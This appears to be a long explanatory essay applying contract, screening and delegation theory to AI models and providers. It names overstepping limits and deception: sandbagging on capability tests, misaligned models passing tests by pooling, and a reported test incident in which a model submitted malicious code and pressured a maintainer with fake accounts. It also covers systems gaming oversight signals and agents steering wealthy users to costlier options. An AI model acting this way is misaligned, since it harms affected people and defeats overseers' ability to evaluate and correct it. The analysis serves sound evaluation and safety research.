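|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, strong model only | Strong | 63 | 44.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.30, both available | Weak | 58 | 40.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.73, both available | Strong | 78.9 | 21.3 | 40.6 |
| 0.10, both available | Weak | 54 | 48.6 | 4.0 |

The customer does best by offering 0.10 and accepting the weak model. With these numbers, the customer loses nothing by not seeing which model is used, since it would choose the weak one even if it could specify the model. The strong model is unattractive because the customer can't see the tokens. If it could see both the model and the tokens, it would choose the strong model, which is worth 62.4 after token costs, compared with 56.6 for the weak one.

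Secrecy about the model does matter if the weak model is slightly worse. With *M* = 50, the weak model leaves the customer 40.5, so a customer who could specify the model would choose the strong one and keep 44.1. But when the customer can't see which model is running, the provider will use the strong one only for a share of at least about 0.48, which would leave the customer 38.0. The customer therefore settles for the weak model and loses 3.6 to secrecy.

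Sreenivas and Larson fitted the quality curve to six small open models from the Llama, DeepSeek and Gemma families, using 2,962 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. To get a close fit, they had to add about 130 to 1,000 "burn-in" tokens, which a model generates before it gets anything right. The fitted ceilings ranged from 50% to 92% accuracy on MATH and from 22% to 68% on MMLU-Pro. They assumed the token costs, and in most pairings they set the stronger model's cost so that a switch would occur. The resulting thresholds therefore provide little information about real prices.

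They then tested whether a simple learning program acting as the provider would find the best strategy by trial and error. In each of 2,000 rounds, the program was given a random share, chose a model and a token budget, and received its profit on 16 questions as feedback. For the two Llama models, the predicted switch was at a share of 0.37 on MATH and 0.59 on MMLU-Pro, and the program switched at 0.41 and 0.63. For most other pairings, the predicted and observed switches were similarly close. On MATH, a second program acting as the customer, facing a provider that had already learned its strategy, settled on nearly the best share.

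This shows that a learner with the right objective can easily find the optimum, although the researchers helped it by choosing inputs that matched the form of the profit formula. Three larger language models told to maximize profit did less well. They used the stronger model more often as the share rose, but they spent too few tokens, and two of them also used the stronger model too often at low shares.

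### When the customer can leave

These payment rules treat the amount of work as fixed, but customers can cancel a subscription or stop sending requests whenever they like. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this freedom can make contracts fail that would otherwise work.

The figures come from a public leaderboard on which AI agents fix bugs in real software. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks at $27.03 per task, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50% at $8.05. These usage prices stand in for the provider's own costs. If the customer commits to a fixed number of tasks, a payment of about $173 per success is enough to make the provider use Opus. That is the $18.98 difference in cost per task divided by the 0.11 difference in success rate.

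Now suppose the customer needs only one success, such as a proof of a particular theorem, and leaves once it has it. The provider receives one payment whichever model it uses. Success takes 1.6 attempts on average with Opus, costing 27.03/0.61 = $44.31, and two with Sonnet, costing $16.10. The provider therefore uses Sonnet, and raising the payment doesn't change this because the provider would receive the higher payment with either model. A provider will choose the cheaper model whenever the ratio of the costs per attempt (here 3.36) exceeds the ratio of the success rates (here 1.22).

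Another contract pays the provider only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of tasks, this rule has the lowest average payment, because an unbroken run of successes is the strongest evidence that the provider used the better model. But if the customer stays until the first failure and then leaves, the provider is never paid, so it prefers the model with the lower total cost. That model is Sonnet, which costs the provider an average of $16.10 before the customer leaves, compared with 27.03/0.39 = $69.31 for Opus. Opus costs more per task and also keeps the customer for longer.

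The contract that Velasevic and colleagues propose uses a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the record so far if the provider used Sonnet, divided by its probability if the provider used Opus. The ratio starts at 1. Sonnet succeeds on 50% of tasks and Opus on 61%, so each success multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.61 = 0.82, and each failure by 0.50/0.39 = 1.28. On leaving, the customer pays a fixed sum *B* if the ratio is 1 or less, which means roughly 56% or more of the tasks succeeded, and otherwise pays nothing.

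This is the earlier test applied to a whole record instead of a single score, with the same formula for *B*. For each rule the customer might use to decide when to leave, *B* must be at least the provider's expected saving divided by the total variation distance between the records the two models would produce. A customer who leaves at the first success will pay only if the first attempt succeeds, so *B* must be at least 28.21/0.11, or about $256. A customer who leaves at the first failure will pay if at least two successes came before it, so *B* must be at least 53.21/(0.61² − 0.50²), or about $436. Since the provider doesn't know which rule the customer follows, the contract has to set *B* to the highest figure for any rule it allows.

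It also needs a maximum length, because the provider's saving grows with every task and *B* doesn't. The paper's calculations for this pair of models use limits of 25 to 200 tasks.

An honest provider may still go unpaid through bad luck. Raising the cutoff from 1 to 1/*a* limits the chance of this to *a*, no matter when the customer leaves, but requires a larger *B*. In this example, the cutoff has to stay below 1.28. Otherwise, a customer who left after one failed task would have to pay for it, and the provider would have no reason to use Opus for that task. So the guarantee is only that an honest provider goes unpaid at most 78% of the time. The model also allows a month's tasks to be judged together, which should help because a batch provides more evidence than a single result.

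### What the customer has to measure

None of these methods requires the customer to see the model at work, but each requires it to know something else.

| Method | What the customer needs |
|---|---|
| Price per character | The text itself |
| Comparison with the genuine model | Outputs or log probabilities, and a trusted copy of the model |
| Payment by score | A score for each answer, how often each model earns each score, and an upper limit on the provider's saving |
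| Share of the output's value | The value of the output, and each model's quality curve and token cost |
| Running likelihood ratio | A result for each task, both models' success rates and costs, and a maximum length |

All three payment rules depend on a measure of quality that both sides accept and that the provider can't manipulate. Tests can provide one for code, but a summary of medical notes is much harder to score. Token counts and response times are unsuitable because a relay can alter both. Scoring also costs money, which most of these models omit. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, a fixed cost of checking every output doesn't change the best share but can make the arrangement not worthwhile.

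The success rates are also uncertain, and the payment depends on the difference between them. The 61% and 50% figures come from a leaderboard with only 50 tasks, so chance alone can easily move each rate by seven percentage points. If the true difference were 5 points instead of 11, the payment per success would have to rise from $173 to $380.

Velasevic and colleagues offer a partial solution, a betting score like the one used to audit relays. To use it, the customer needs to know only the success rate the provider promised. The score rises when results fall short of that rate. This is enough to judge the provider's record, but working out how much to pay for a good one still requires knowing both models' success rates and costs.

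In the theory, the customer writes the contract, but AI providers normally set their own prices. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect that if a few providers dominate the market, only large customers will be able to negotiate payment by results. They also report that some providers already promote it. For example, Amazon's 2026 guidance suggests paying an AI recruiter a fee for each successful candidate screened and another for each hire.

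Smaller customers may have to rely on reputation. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes reputation as a disciplining force, since clients pay more to agents with a good record. But a secret switch hurts a provider's reputation only if enough customers notice that the answers have become worse.

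## How can a principal learn what the agent knows or what kind of agent it is?

A provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model does so after taking the job, but providers also know things before a job begins, such as how much the work will cost them. They have little reason to be candid about this, because a customer who believes the work is expensive will pay more for it. A principal therefore can't rely on asking, but it can use what economists call screening, which means designing its offer so that the agent's choice reveals what the agent knows.

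### A menu for two types of provider

Suppose a firm wants a provider to translate parts of an old program into a modern language. The firm starts with the parts it uses most, so each part is worth less than the one before. Translating *q* parts is worth 20*q* − *q*²/2 to the firm. The provider's model handles the old language either well, at a cost of 4 per part, or badly, at a cost of 8. The provider knows which, but the firm knows only that the two are equally likely. This is Laffont and Martimort's screening model with invented numbers. They call the low-cost provider the efficient type and the high-cost provider the inefficient type.

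If the firm knew the provider's cost, it would order parts until the last one was worth what it cost. The last part is worth 20 − *q*, so the firm would order 16 parts from an efficient provider and 12 from an inefficient one. It would pay the efficient provider 64 and keep 128, or pay the inefficient one 96 and keep 72. The payments would just cover the provider's costs, and the firm would keep an average of 100.

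If the firm offers both deals without knowing the provider's type, an efficient provider will choose the smaller job, since 96 for 12 parts leaves it a profit of 48, while 64 for 16 parts leaves it nothing. To make it choose the larger job, the firm has to raise the payment for that job by 48, to 112. This 48 is an information rent, meaning an agency rent that comes from private knowledge. The firm is left with 80 if the provider is efficient and 72 if it isn't, an average of 76.

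The firm can do better by making the smaller job less tempting. If that job consists of *q* parts, the firm must pay 8*q* for it, so an efficient provider that poses as inefficient earns 4*q*. The rent therefore depends only on how much the firm orders from the inefficient type. The firm's expected payoff is

½(128 − 4*q*) + ½(12*q* − *q*²/2) = 64 + 4*q* − *q*²/4,

which is greatest at *q* = 8. Reducing the smaller job from 12 parts to 8 lowers the rent from 48 to 32 and raises the firm's expected payoff from 76 to 80. Dropping the twelfth part saves 4 if the provider is efficient and loses only 0.5 if it is inefficient. Dropping the eighth would still save 4 but would lose 4.5, so the firm stops there. It has no reason to change the larger job, because no inefficient provider wants to pose as efficient.

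| What the firm does | Efficient provider | Inefficient provider | Firm keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the cost | 16 parts for 64 | 12 parts for 96 | 100 |
| Offers everyone the same deal | 12 parts for 96 | 12 parts for 96 | 72 |
| Offers a menu with the first-best quantities | 16 parts for 112 | 12 parts for 96 | 76 |
| Offers the best menu | 16 parts for 96 | 8 parts for 64 | 80 |
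| Deals only with an efficient provider | 16 parts for 64 | No job | 64 |

The smaller job shrinks further as efficient providers become more common. If ν is the probability that the provider is efficient, the best quantity satisfies

20 − *q* = 8 + 4ν/(1 − ν).

When ν reaches three quarters, *q* falls to zero and the firm stops dealing with inefficient providers, even though their work would still be worth more than it costs.

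A rough outside signal of the provider's type can remove the rent entirely. Suppose that after the provider has chosen a job, a benchmark result shows how well its model handles the old language, and that such results are right three times in four. The firm again orders 12 parts from a provider that claims high costs, but it pays 120 if the benchmark supports the claim and 24 if it doesn't. An inefficient provider receives 96 on average and breaks even. An efficient one making the same claim would receive 48 on average, which only covers its costs, so it gains nothing over taking the larger job for 64. The firm then keeps the full 100. Laffont and Martimort show that almost any informative signal can remove the rent this way, but the agent has to accept large losses. In the example, an honest inefficient provider loses 72 whenever the benchmark is wrong.

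### Why the firm need only ask for the type

The firm cannot do better still with a longer menu, a questionnaire or several rounds of messages. According to the revelation principle, a principal can achieve the same result as any such procedure by asking the agent for its type and making the truth the agent's best answer.

To prove this, suppose that under some elaborate procedure an efficient provider does best by sending message A and an inefficient one by sending message B. The firm can instead ask each provider its costs, and promise to treat the answer "4" as it would have treated A and the answer "8" as it would have treated B. An efficient provider that answered "8" would get the outcome of sending B, which it did not prefer under the original procedure, so it answers truthfully. The same reasoning applies to an inefficient provider. With two types of provider, the firm therefore needs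 a menu of only two options.

The principle only saves the firm from searching for a cleverer procedure. To get honest reports, even with the best menu in the example, the firm still has to pay a rent of 32 and leave four parts untranslated that were worth translating.

According to Laffont and Martimort, Allan Gibbard proved a version of the revelation principle in 1973 while studying voting rules, and the name first appeared in a 1982 paper by David Baron and Roger Myerson. Novikov considers Burkov's "fair play principle" of 1969 a counterpart.

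### What screening requires of an AI model

Screening works only if different types of agent rank the options differently. In the best menu, the larger job requires eight more parts and pays 32 more. Those eight parts cost an efficient provider 32 and an inefficient one 64, so only the efficient provider is willing to take them on.

An AI model might hide its ability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into computer systems, and restricts any model that can. A capable model that wants to avoid restrictions gains by appearing weak, much as the efficient provider gains by appearing expensive. The developer could respond by rewarding models that demonstrate more ability with something they value, such as more computing time for harder tasks. A weak model could not claim this reward because it would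 fail the tasks. Ability suits screening well in this respect, provided that the model values what the developer offers.

Aims are harder to screen for, because a model with bad aims may be able to do whatever a model with good aims does. A developer could look for options that only a misaligned model would choose, such as stealing a password. But if the model expects to lose its freedom by taking the password, it may rank the options as an aligned model does.

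The principal must also keep its promises. Once an efficient provider has revealed itself by choosing 16 parts for 96, the firm would like to pay only 64. If an inefficient provider has chosen 8 parts, both sides could gain by raising the order to 12. But if providers expect that increase, an efficient one can again make 48 by posing as inefficient, so the menu no longer gets it to reveal its type. Laffont and Martimort point out that renegotiation can therefore weaken the incentive to tell the truth even when it benefits both sides.

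A developer would find it especially hard to keep a promise not to act against a model because of what it reveals. Developers test for dangerous abilities in order to act on the results, so a promise not to restrict a model that reveals one would defeat much of the purpose. A promise to leave a model alone if it admits to bad aims would be even worse. The developer could promise a smaller reward for candour, but the model could not go to court if the developer broke that promise, and the developer can retrain the model afterwards.

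Finally, the agent must know its own type when it chooses. If a risk-neutral provider learned its costs only after signing, the firm could sell it the whole project in advance for 100 and pay no rent. If the provider never learned its costs, the firm could learn nothing about them from its choice. A model may also be unaware of an ability that a different prompt or further training would bring out. In that case, a poor score is not evidence of sandbagging, and rewarding the model for candour will not improve it.

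The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. The institute found that models could sometimes sandbag, or strategically underperform, when prompted to, but it had no evidence at that time of models doing so spontaneously. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a model that sandbagged successfully would look like a weak model.

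### Why good behaviour under test may reveal little

Rauba and colleagues suggest that principals use stronger screening and evaluation to deal with models that misrepresent themselves, and that these methods should distinguish superficial from robust alignment. An evaluation can do this only if superficially aligned models behave differently in it from robustly aligned ones.

Suppose a developer releases every model that behaves well in its tests. An aligned model behaves well. A misaligned model would gain 1 by breaking the rules during the test but 10 by passing and being free to pursue its aims after release, so it behaves well too. Economists call this pooling, where different types act the same way and an observer can't tell them apart by their behavior. To separate the types, the developer would have to offer a temptation worth more than 10, or keep the model from recognizing the test.

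If the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, and every misaligned model recognizes the test, the chance is still 10% after the model passes. If a misaligned model recognizes the test only half the time and otherwise fails it, a pass lowers the chance to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If it recognizes the test 90% of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.1%.

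Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, and the suspicion can influence what they do. In Anthropic's automated audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

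Awareness of a test doesn't by itself produce pooling. In its published guidance, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did so, its test results would be informative even if it recognized every test. A developer therefore needs to know how differently the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which can't be learned by counting how often it suspects one.

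A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI (2026) found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the model had access to the real internet. It went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs.

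To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran simulated versions of the incident. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its answers therefore did not reliably predict its actions, which is a problem for any screening method that relies on what a model reports. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

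Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. The pooling example supports this recommendation, because a misaligned model has a reason to imitate an aligned one but not vice versa. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour, though the model may have been honestly mistaken about what was real.

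Newer models behaved better in the follow-up tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being evaluated explains this. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a recognizable test, so more tests of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Researchers could learn more by repeating a scenario with fewer signs that it is a test and checking whether the improvement lasts.

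### Could a request for human input be a signal?

In screening, the principal designs the options. The agent can also send a signal on its own initiative, as when the seller of a used car offers a warranty. The warranty is informative because it costs the seller of a bad car more in repairs.

Michael Spence introduced the idea of signaling in 1973, using education as an example. Suppose an employer pays 100 to workers with a degree and 60 to those without. An able worker would give up 20 to avoid the effort of earning a degree, and a less able one would give up 50. Earning the degree would leave the able worker 20 better off and the less able one 10 worse off, so only able workers earn it. The employer can then tell the two groups apart even if the degree teaches nothing.

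Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input might serve as a similar signal. A human who steps in replaces the system's preferred action with their own. An aligned system loses little from this, since the two actions will usually be the same or nearly so, but a misaligned system loses more. A misaligned system should therefore be less willing to ask.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also see that a system could exploit a human who counts only how often it asks. The system can ask about decisions on which it agrees with the human or has little to lose, and go ahead alone with the others. Suppose a misaligned system disagrees with its user on two decisions out of ten. It can ask about the other eight without giving anything up, and it will look very deferential. They think a more complex design that also accounts for what the system asks about might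 still work.

Such a design would have to identify the decisions on which a misaligned system has most to lose by asking. A principal who could identify these decisions could require approval for them, and would not need the signal to stay in control. The signal would be useful mainly for deciding how far to trust the system on other decisions. Even then, a misaligned system would have to lose more by asking than it would gain from that trust. The number of requests is also hard to interpret, because a well-meaning system should ask more often when it knows little about its user's wishes than when it knows them well.

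### When the user is the one with something to hide

A personal AI agent reverses the usual problem, because it may learn things that its user would not tell a seller. The user gives it access to emails and personal records so that it can choose well. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents recommend more expensive options to users they take to be wealthy.

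The researchers created 32 fictional users, all named Alex, covering every combination of five two-valued attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The users made requests that contained no information about wealth, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. The lists covered flights from $91 to $883, health insurance from $85 to $1,350 a month, and doctoral programmes in computer science. Since every user had the same options at the same prices, any difference in the recommendations had to come from the agent's selection. The researchers ran 325,000 trials with 13 models and varied how much each agent could find out about the user.

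Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users in every domain with usable results. The table shows the difference in average recommended price for five of the models.

| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
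| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the difference came from higher prices for wealthy users. Compared with agents that had no information about the user, agents with access to personal data recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more and poorer users flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, the recommended options cost $172 more for wealthy users and $14 less for poorer ones.

These gaps alone do not show that the agents failed their users, because a wealthy traveller may prefer a more comfortable seat and the study had no real users whose satisfaction could be measured. Trials in which the user asked for the cheapest option provide clearer evidence. In those trials, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones, a gap of $208. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so most of their behaviour in the other trials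 could have been guesses about what the user wanted. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed anything other than price.

Priyanshu and colleagues call this "adversarial delegation", although they don't assume that the agents have intentions or even a utility function. The name suggests more conflict than the experiment shows. A seller who knows a customer is rich can profit by charging more, but these agents earned nothing from expensive tickets. A mistaken belief about what wealthy people want would produce the same results as a preference for expensive options.

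Whatever the cause, a wealthy user who wants a cheap flight is in a similar position to the efficient provider and does better by appearing poorer. Hiding wealth from one's own agent is hard, though. When the researchers blocked access to the financial attribute, the gap for flights fell to about $10 to $20 in the capable models. But when they blocked employment data instead, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance grew by 40%, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial data still available to it.

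Agents could also work out a user's wealth from emails alone. When they had the full inbox but no profile, the gap for flights was on average a third as large as when they had direct access to the profile. Opening fewer emails did not always narrow the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 after opening only two emails and $59 with the full inbox, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of $175 after two emails and $91 with the full inbox. When Gemini could open only two emails, it chose the two financial ones in 97% of trials, so it saw little else about the user.

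A numerical price limit worked better than a request for the cheapest option. The limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suspect that a model may interpret "cheapest" relative to the user's inferred budget, whereas a number is less ambiguous.

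## How much freedom should a better-informed agent have when payment cannot steer it?

The menus in the last section work because the firm can vary what it pays. A user who hands a task to an AI model usually can't do this, because the model receives no payment and the user has no part in its training. The user can still decide which files the model may open, how much it may spend and what it may do without asking. Economists study this kind of control as the delegation problem, in which the principal chooses a delegation set, the actions the agent may choose from, and the agent takes the one it prefers.

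In his 1978 dissertation and a 1984 paper, Holmström posed the problem of which actions a principal should let a better-informed agent choose from. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) describes this problem as one where the principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens. If the principal permits only a few actions, the agent can't make full use of what it knows, but permitting many lets it pursue its own aims.

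The principal could instead ask the agent for a report and use a formula to turn it into an action. But an agent that knows the formula can pick the report that leads to the action it likes best, so the formula amounts to offering a set of actions. *Communication in Settings with No Transfers* (Melumad and Shibano, 1991) proved that no other mechanism improves on the best delegation set. It also found that when the two sides disagree enough, communication helps the principal and leaves the agent worse off. An AI model has no say in such an arrangement, though an employee might resist it.

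### The best cap on a biased agent

Suppose a retailer lets an AI model order fruit. The right order, θ, in thousands of crates, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The model can work out θ from sales data that nobody at the retailer has time to read, but its training rewarded it for avoiding empty shelves, so it prefers to order θ + *b*. If the order is *a*, the retailer loses (*a* − θ)² and the model loses (*a* − θ − *b*)². *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) sets out Holmström's benchmark with these assumptions.

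Under a cap of *c*, the model orders θ + *b* if the cap allows it and *c* otherwise. The retailer loses *b*² whenever θ is below *c* − *b*, and (*c* − θ)² whenever it is above. The expected loss is therefore

*b*²(*c* − *b*) + [*b*³ + (1 − *c*)³]/3.

As the cap *c* rises, the expected loss changes at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)², which is zero at *c* = 1 − *b*. With this cap, the loss is *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

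If *b* is 0.2, the retailer should cap orders at 800 crates. The cap binds when the right order is above 600, and the right order in those cases averages 800, so the retailer has no reason to move the cap.

| Rule, when the model prefers 200 crates too many | Expected loss | Typical error (square root of the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| The model orders freely | 0.040 | 200 crates |
| Orders capped at 800 | 0.029 | 171 crates |
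| Order fixed at 500 | 0.083 | 289 crates |

The cap should be lower when the bias, *b*, is larger. The model's preferred order is never below *b*, so once *b* reaches one half, the model would always order the cap, 1 − *b*. The retailer then does best to fix the order at 500 and ignore the model's information.

In general, an agent whose interests are closer to the principal's should have more discretion. To apply this rule, the principal has to know how far apart their interests are. If the retailer believes the bias is 200 crates when it is 400, its cap of 800 gives an expected loss of 0.088, which is worse than a fixed order. The right cap of 600 would give 0.075. Overestimating the bias raises the loss much less. If the bias is only 100, a cap of 800 gives a loss of 0.010, compared with 0.009 for the right cap.

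If the retailer knows the bias exactly, a simpler remedy might be to subtract 200 from every order. In the theory this fails, because an agent that expects the correction adds 200 beforehand. But nothing would lead a model to do this if it has no information about the correction and isn't trained further on the results. Caps are therefore most useful when the principal knows the bias only roughly, or when the model can learn what happens to its output.

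### Removing the options in between

A cap leaves the agent an unbroken range of choices. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that such a range is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. It may not be best when the agent's preferred action responds too little to circumstances. For example, a model that sorts insurance claims might cautiously mark nearly all of them "possibly fraudulent". Removing that category would force it to use the information it has about each claim.

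Gaps in the allowed choices also help when only a few circumstances can arise. Anesi and Seidmann describe a jury that suspects murder but has weak evidence, and might compromise by convicting on a lesser charge. The judge prevents this by telling jurors to convict only on a charge they find proven. Similarly, if the right order for fruit is always 0, 500 or 1,000 crates, the retailer can allow only those three orders. When the right order is 500, the model's bias favors 700, but it orders 500 because that is closer to 700 than 1,000 is. It also orders correctly in the other two cases.

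Anesi and Seidmann also prove that for any intermediate bias, the principal can do better with an agent that knows less. Suppose again that every order from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely to be right, but the model can tell only whether the right order is above or below 500. The retailer allows orders of 250 and 750. When the right order is in the lower half, the model's preferred order is 450 on average, which is closer to 250 than to 750, so it orders 250. The expected loss is 0.021, compared with 0.029 for a fully informed model under the best cap. The fully informed model does worse because it can distinguish many more cases and inflates its order in most of them. Operators control what a model reads, so they could limit its information deliberately. But these two options wouldn't work if the bias were above 250, because the model would then order 750 every time.

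An agent too biased to be trusted with one decision may still be useful when there are two. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (Kleiner, 2026) considers two independent decisions with the same bias in each. When the bias is one half or more, the principal should fix the sum of the two actions and let the agent choose the difference. In the retailer's case, the retailer would fix the total at 1,000 crates and let the model divide them between strawberries and cherries. The model's bias toward ordering too much is the same for both fruits, so it divides the crates as the retailer would. The expected loss per fruit falls from 0.083 to 0.042, however large the bias.

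### When the principal doesn't know what to expect

All these calculations use the probability that each order is the right one, which a retailer entering a new market wouldn't know. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for a principal who knows the range of possible circumstances but not their probabilities, and who judges each rule by its largest expected loss across those circumstances.

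By this standard, no fixed delegation set beats full freedom while *b* is below one half. If a set lets the order respond to what the model knows, then in some circumstance the model gets exactly what it wants, or something even further from the right order, and the retailer loses at least *b*². With full freedom, it never loses more than that. The earlier cap of 1 − *b* also has a worst loss of *b*², so a retailer that is unsure of the probabilities can keep the cap without weakening its guarantee. Above one half, the best fixed rule is to order 500 crates every time, which is never more than 500 crates off.

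Randomizing the set improves the guarantee. In an example from He and colleagues with a bias of 500 crates, the principal fixes the order at 250 with probability one third and otherwise allows anything from 500 to 1,000. This lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to 0.1875, because the two sets do badly in different circumstances.

The best random rule always offers a default action,

*a*₀ = *b*(1 − ½*e*^(1 − 1/*b*)),

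and never offers anything between *a*₀ and 2*b* − *a*₀. Sometimes it adds a range of higher actions, with random upper and lower limits. For a bias of 500, the default is 408 crates and the gap extends to 592. The gap is necessary because the model wants at least 500 crates even when the right order is zero, so it would take 420 over 408 if it could. The worst expected loss is *a*₀², or 0.166. For a bias of 200, however, the rule only lowers the worst loss from 0.0400 to 0.0393, which hardly justifies a random spending limit.

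He and colleagues also show that a principal that knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias should use the rule that is best for an agent with that maximum bias. The principal still has to know the direction of the bias and a limit on its size. The retailer could estimate both from past orders, but nobody can name a convincing limit for a model that may have hidden aims. *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026), one of the two September papers, shows that the principal should allow no discretion if the bias is at least as large as the whole range of right actions.

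They also find that a principal who knows nothing about how several decisions are related does not benefit from linking them. If the retailer fixes the total at 1,000 crates and each fruit turns out to need 1,000, an even split will leave each order 500 short.

### What changes when the principal can overrule

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who signs whatever her engineers propose has formal authority, but the engineers have real authority. If she learns more about engineering, she will overrule them more often. This increases her control but gives the engineers less reason to investigate, since their findings are less likely to affect the decision.

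A finished model does not become discouraged in this way. After a reviewer rejects its proposal, it will read just as many files for the next one, unless its instructions or memory have changed. The effect could still arise in training if a developer penalizes the use of computing and supervisors often replace the model's answer before it is scored. Extra research will then rarely raise the score, and training may favour doing less of it. The provider may also use less computing for answers that it expects a customer to discard.

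The person working alongside the AI system is more likely to lose motivation. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model to a firm with both a human agent and an AI system. The system needs no effort to gather information, and when it succeeds, it recommends what is best for the firm.

For example, suppose a firm is hiring. The best candidate is worth 100 to the firm, and the hiring manager's favourite is worth 90. The manager gets a benefit of 0.8 from hiring the favourite and 0.4 from hiring the best candidate. The manager can identify the candidates with probability *e* by making an effort that lowers the manager's payoff by *e*²/2. The AI system identifies them half the time. If neither succeeds, the firm hires nobody.

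If the AI system has the final decision, the manager's work matters only in the half of cases where the system fails. The expected benefit of that work is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 per unit of *e*, so the manager chooses *e* = 0.4. If the manager has the final decision, the manager's work yields 0.8 when it succeeds. When it fails, the system's recommendation still yields 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The expected benefit per unit of *e* is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the manager chooses *e* = 0.6.

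| AI system's chance of success | Firm's average gain if the AI decides | Firm's average gain if the manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | – | 72 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 74 |
| 0.9 | 91 | 90 |

With these numbers, a system that succeeds 30% of the time is worse than none, because the manager relies on it too much. A system that succeeds half the time is useful as an adviser but should not make the decision. At 90%, the firm should let the system decide. Athey and colleagues show that AI authority is always best once the system's chance of success reaches the share of the firm's maximum gain that the manager's favourite would bring, which is 0.9 here.

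Strangely, the model also implies that a firm may want to make its AI system less reliable than it could be, so that people don't "fall asleep at the wheel". The firm may even want an "antagonistic" system, whose recommendations the manager dislikes so much that they work hard to avoid them. Both conclusions assume that the manager knows how reliable the system is and adjusts accordingly. The analysis leaves out pay, and a bonus for good hires might motivate the manager without making the system worse.

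### Trusting an agent with any problem, or only with some

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, object that classic delegation models assume the principal knows the agent's bias, which is unrealistic for AI systems. They ask when a principal should let an agent decide if the principal is uncertain about the agent's alignment (how close its values are to the principal's), accuracy (how good its beliefs are) and reach (what it can do).

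Handing over every possible decision requires extreme trust. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that a principal who would delegate every decision to an agent that shares her values must defer to its expectations about everything. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect the same. Herrmann and colleagues extend the analysis to agents with different values, proving that a principal who would delegate every problem must come to agree with the agent's preferences between actions once she learns its beliefs and values.

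The requirements are much weaker for a limited class of decisions. In one example, the principal thinks rain is as likely as not, and she may be offered a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. The agent will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal believes the agent is underconfident, so she takes "60%" to mean certain rain and "40%" to mean none. At a price of 0.5, the agent buys only when it will rain, which is ideal. At 0.9, the agent never buys, although the principal would want to if she heard it say "60%". But she wouldn't have bought at that price on her own either, so she loses nothing by delegating. Delegation doesn't make her worse off at any price, even though she sometimes disagrees with what the agent does.

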